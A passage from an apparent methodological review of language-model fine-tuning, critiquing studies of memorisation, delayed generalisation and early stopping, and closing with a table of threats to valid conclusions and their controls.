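This definition of memorisation is much weaker than the causal one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, in a single pass through the data, the loss on a text can settle before the model has trained on it. They attribute this to what the model has learned from other data. A low, stable loss may therefore already reflect generalisation, in which case the delay separates two kinds of generalisation.

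The sharpest curves in the study also have a selection problem. Li and colleagues grouped test samples by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly, then matched these groups to training groups with similar text. Accuracy in each test group is bound to jump at its checkpoint, just as accuracy on samples chosen for earlier failures is bound to rise. The curves for whole areas avoid this problem and are better evidence of a delay. A stronger test would group the samples by something other than the model's later answers, such as their subject, and follow all of them.

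Li and colleagues found that after the loss settled, different samples took increasingly similar routes through the experts. They propose measuring this similarity to monitor generalisation without a test set. Its correlation with benchmark accuracy was above 0.9 in every area, but it was calculated from fewer than ten checkpoints of one run. Almost any quantity that changes steadily during training would correlate strongly with a benchmark score that is also rising.

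### Whether to stop at the first peak

For isolated facts with mostly correct labels, there is little reason to expect a second peak. Gekhman and colleagues chose the best of all 50 epochs, so they would have found any higher peak later in the run, but the best epoch was among the first ten or so. Stopping near the first peak is therefore reasonable if the developer mainly wants to protect old knowledge.

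If the task has a rule to learn, or if some labels are wrong, it is safer to run at least one experiment well past the first peak. The developer can save every checkpoint, choose among them afterwards and use the result to set the early-stopping patience for later runs. No fixed multiple of the time to the first peak is long enough to rule out grokking, so the developer has to set the limit based on the training budget.

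Accuracy on the new task can rise a second time without old knowledge recovering. For example, a model could learn to add after a long delay while its knowledge of capitals continues to decline. The developer therefore still needs the held-out known curve, and may have to choose between the checkpoint that is best at the task and an earlier one that has lost less old knowledge.

### Threats and controls

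| Threat | False conclusion | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | The model forgot known examples and learned unknown ones | Measure both groups again before training, with fresh samples |
| A test set made of old failures | Training improved the model overall | Use an unselected test set, or a control run on the same groups |
| Noise on single questions | The model learned or forgot a particular fact | Take several samples per question and repeat the run |
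| Ceilings and floors | One group learned faster, or old knowledge is intact | Plot log-probabilities and compare groups with similar starting scores |
| A change of prompt format | A change in format is a change in knowledge | Test the starting model in the new format and every checkpoint with the grading prompts |
| Guessable answers | The model learned individual facts | Compare with the most common answer, held-out unknown examples and a run with shuffled answers |
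| Rarity | Lack of prior knowledge caused the slow fitting | Match facts by popularity and answer length, or assign prior knowledge at random |
| Choosing the best of many checkpoints | Accuracy peaked and then fell | Choose on one held-out set, measure on a second and repeat the run |
| Learning-rate decay | The model has stopped changing for good | Use a constant rate or try a second schedule |
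| Accuracy and loss disagree | There is a single best checkpoint | Plot both and choose the deciding measure in advance |
| Late improvement | The first peak is the highest | Continue at least one run well past the peak and keep all checkpoints |
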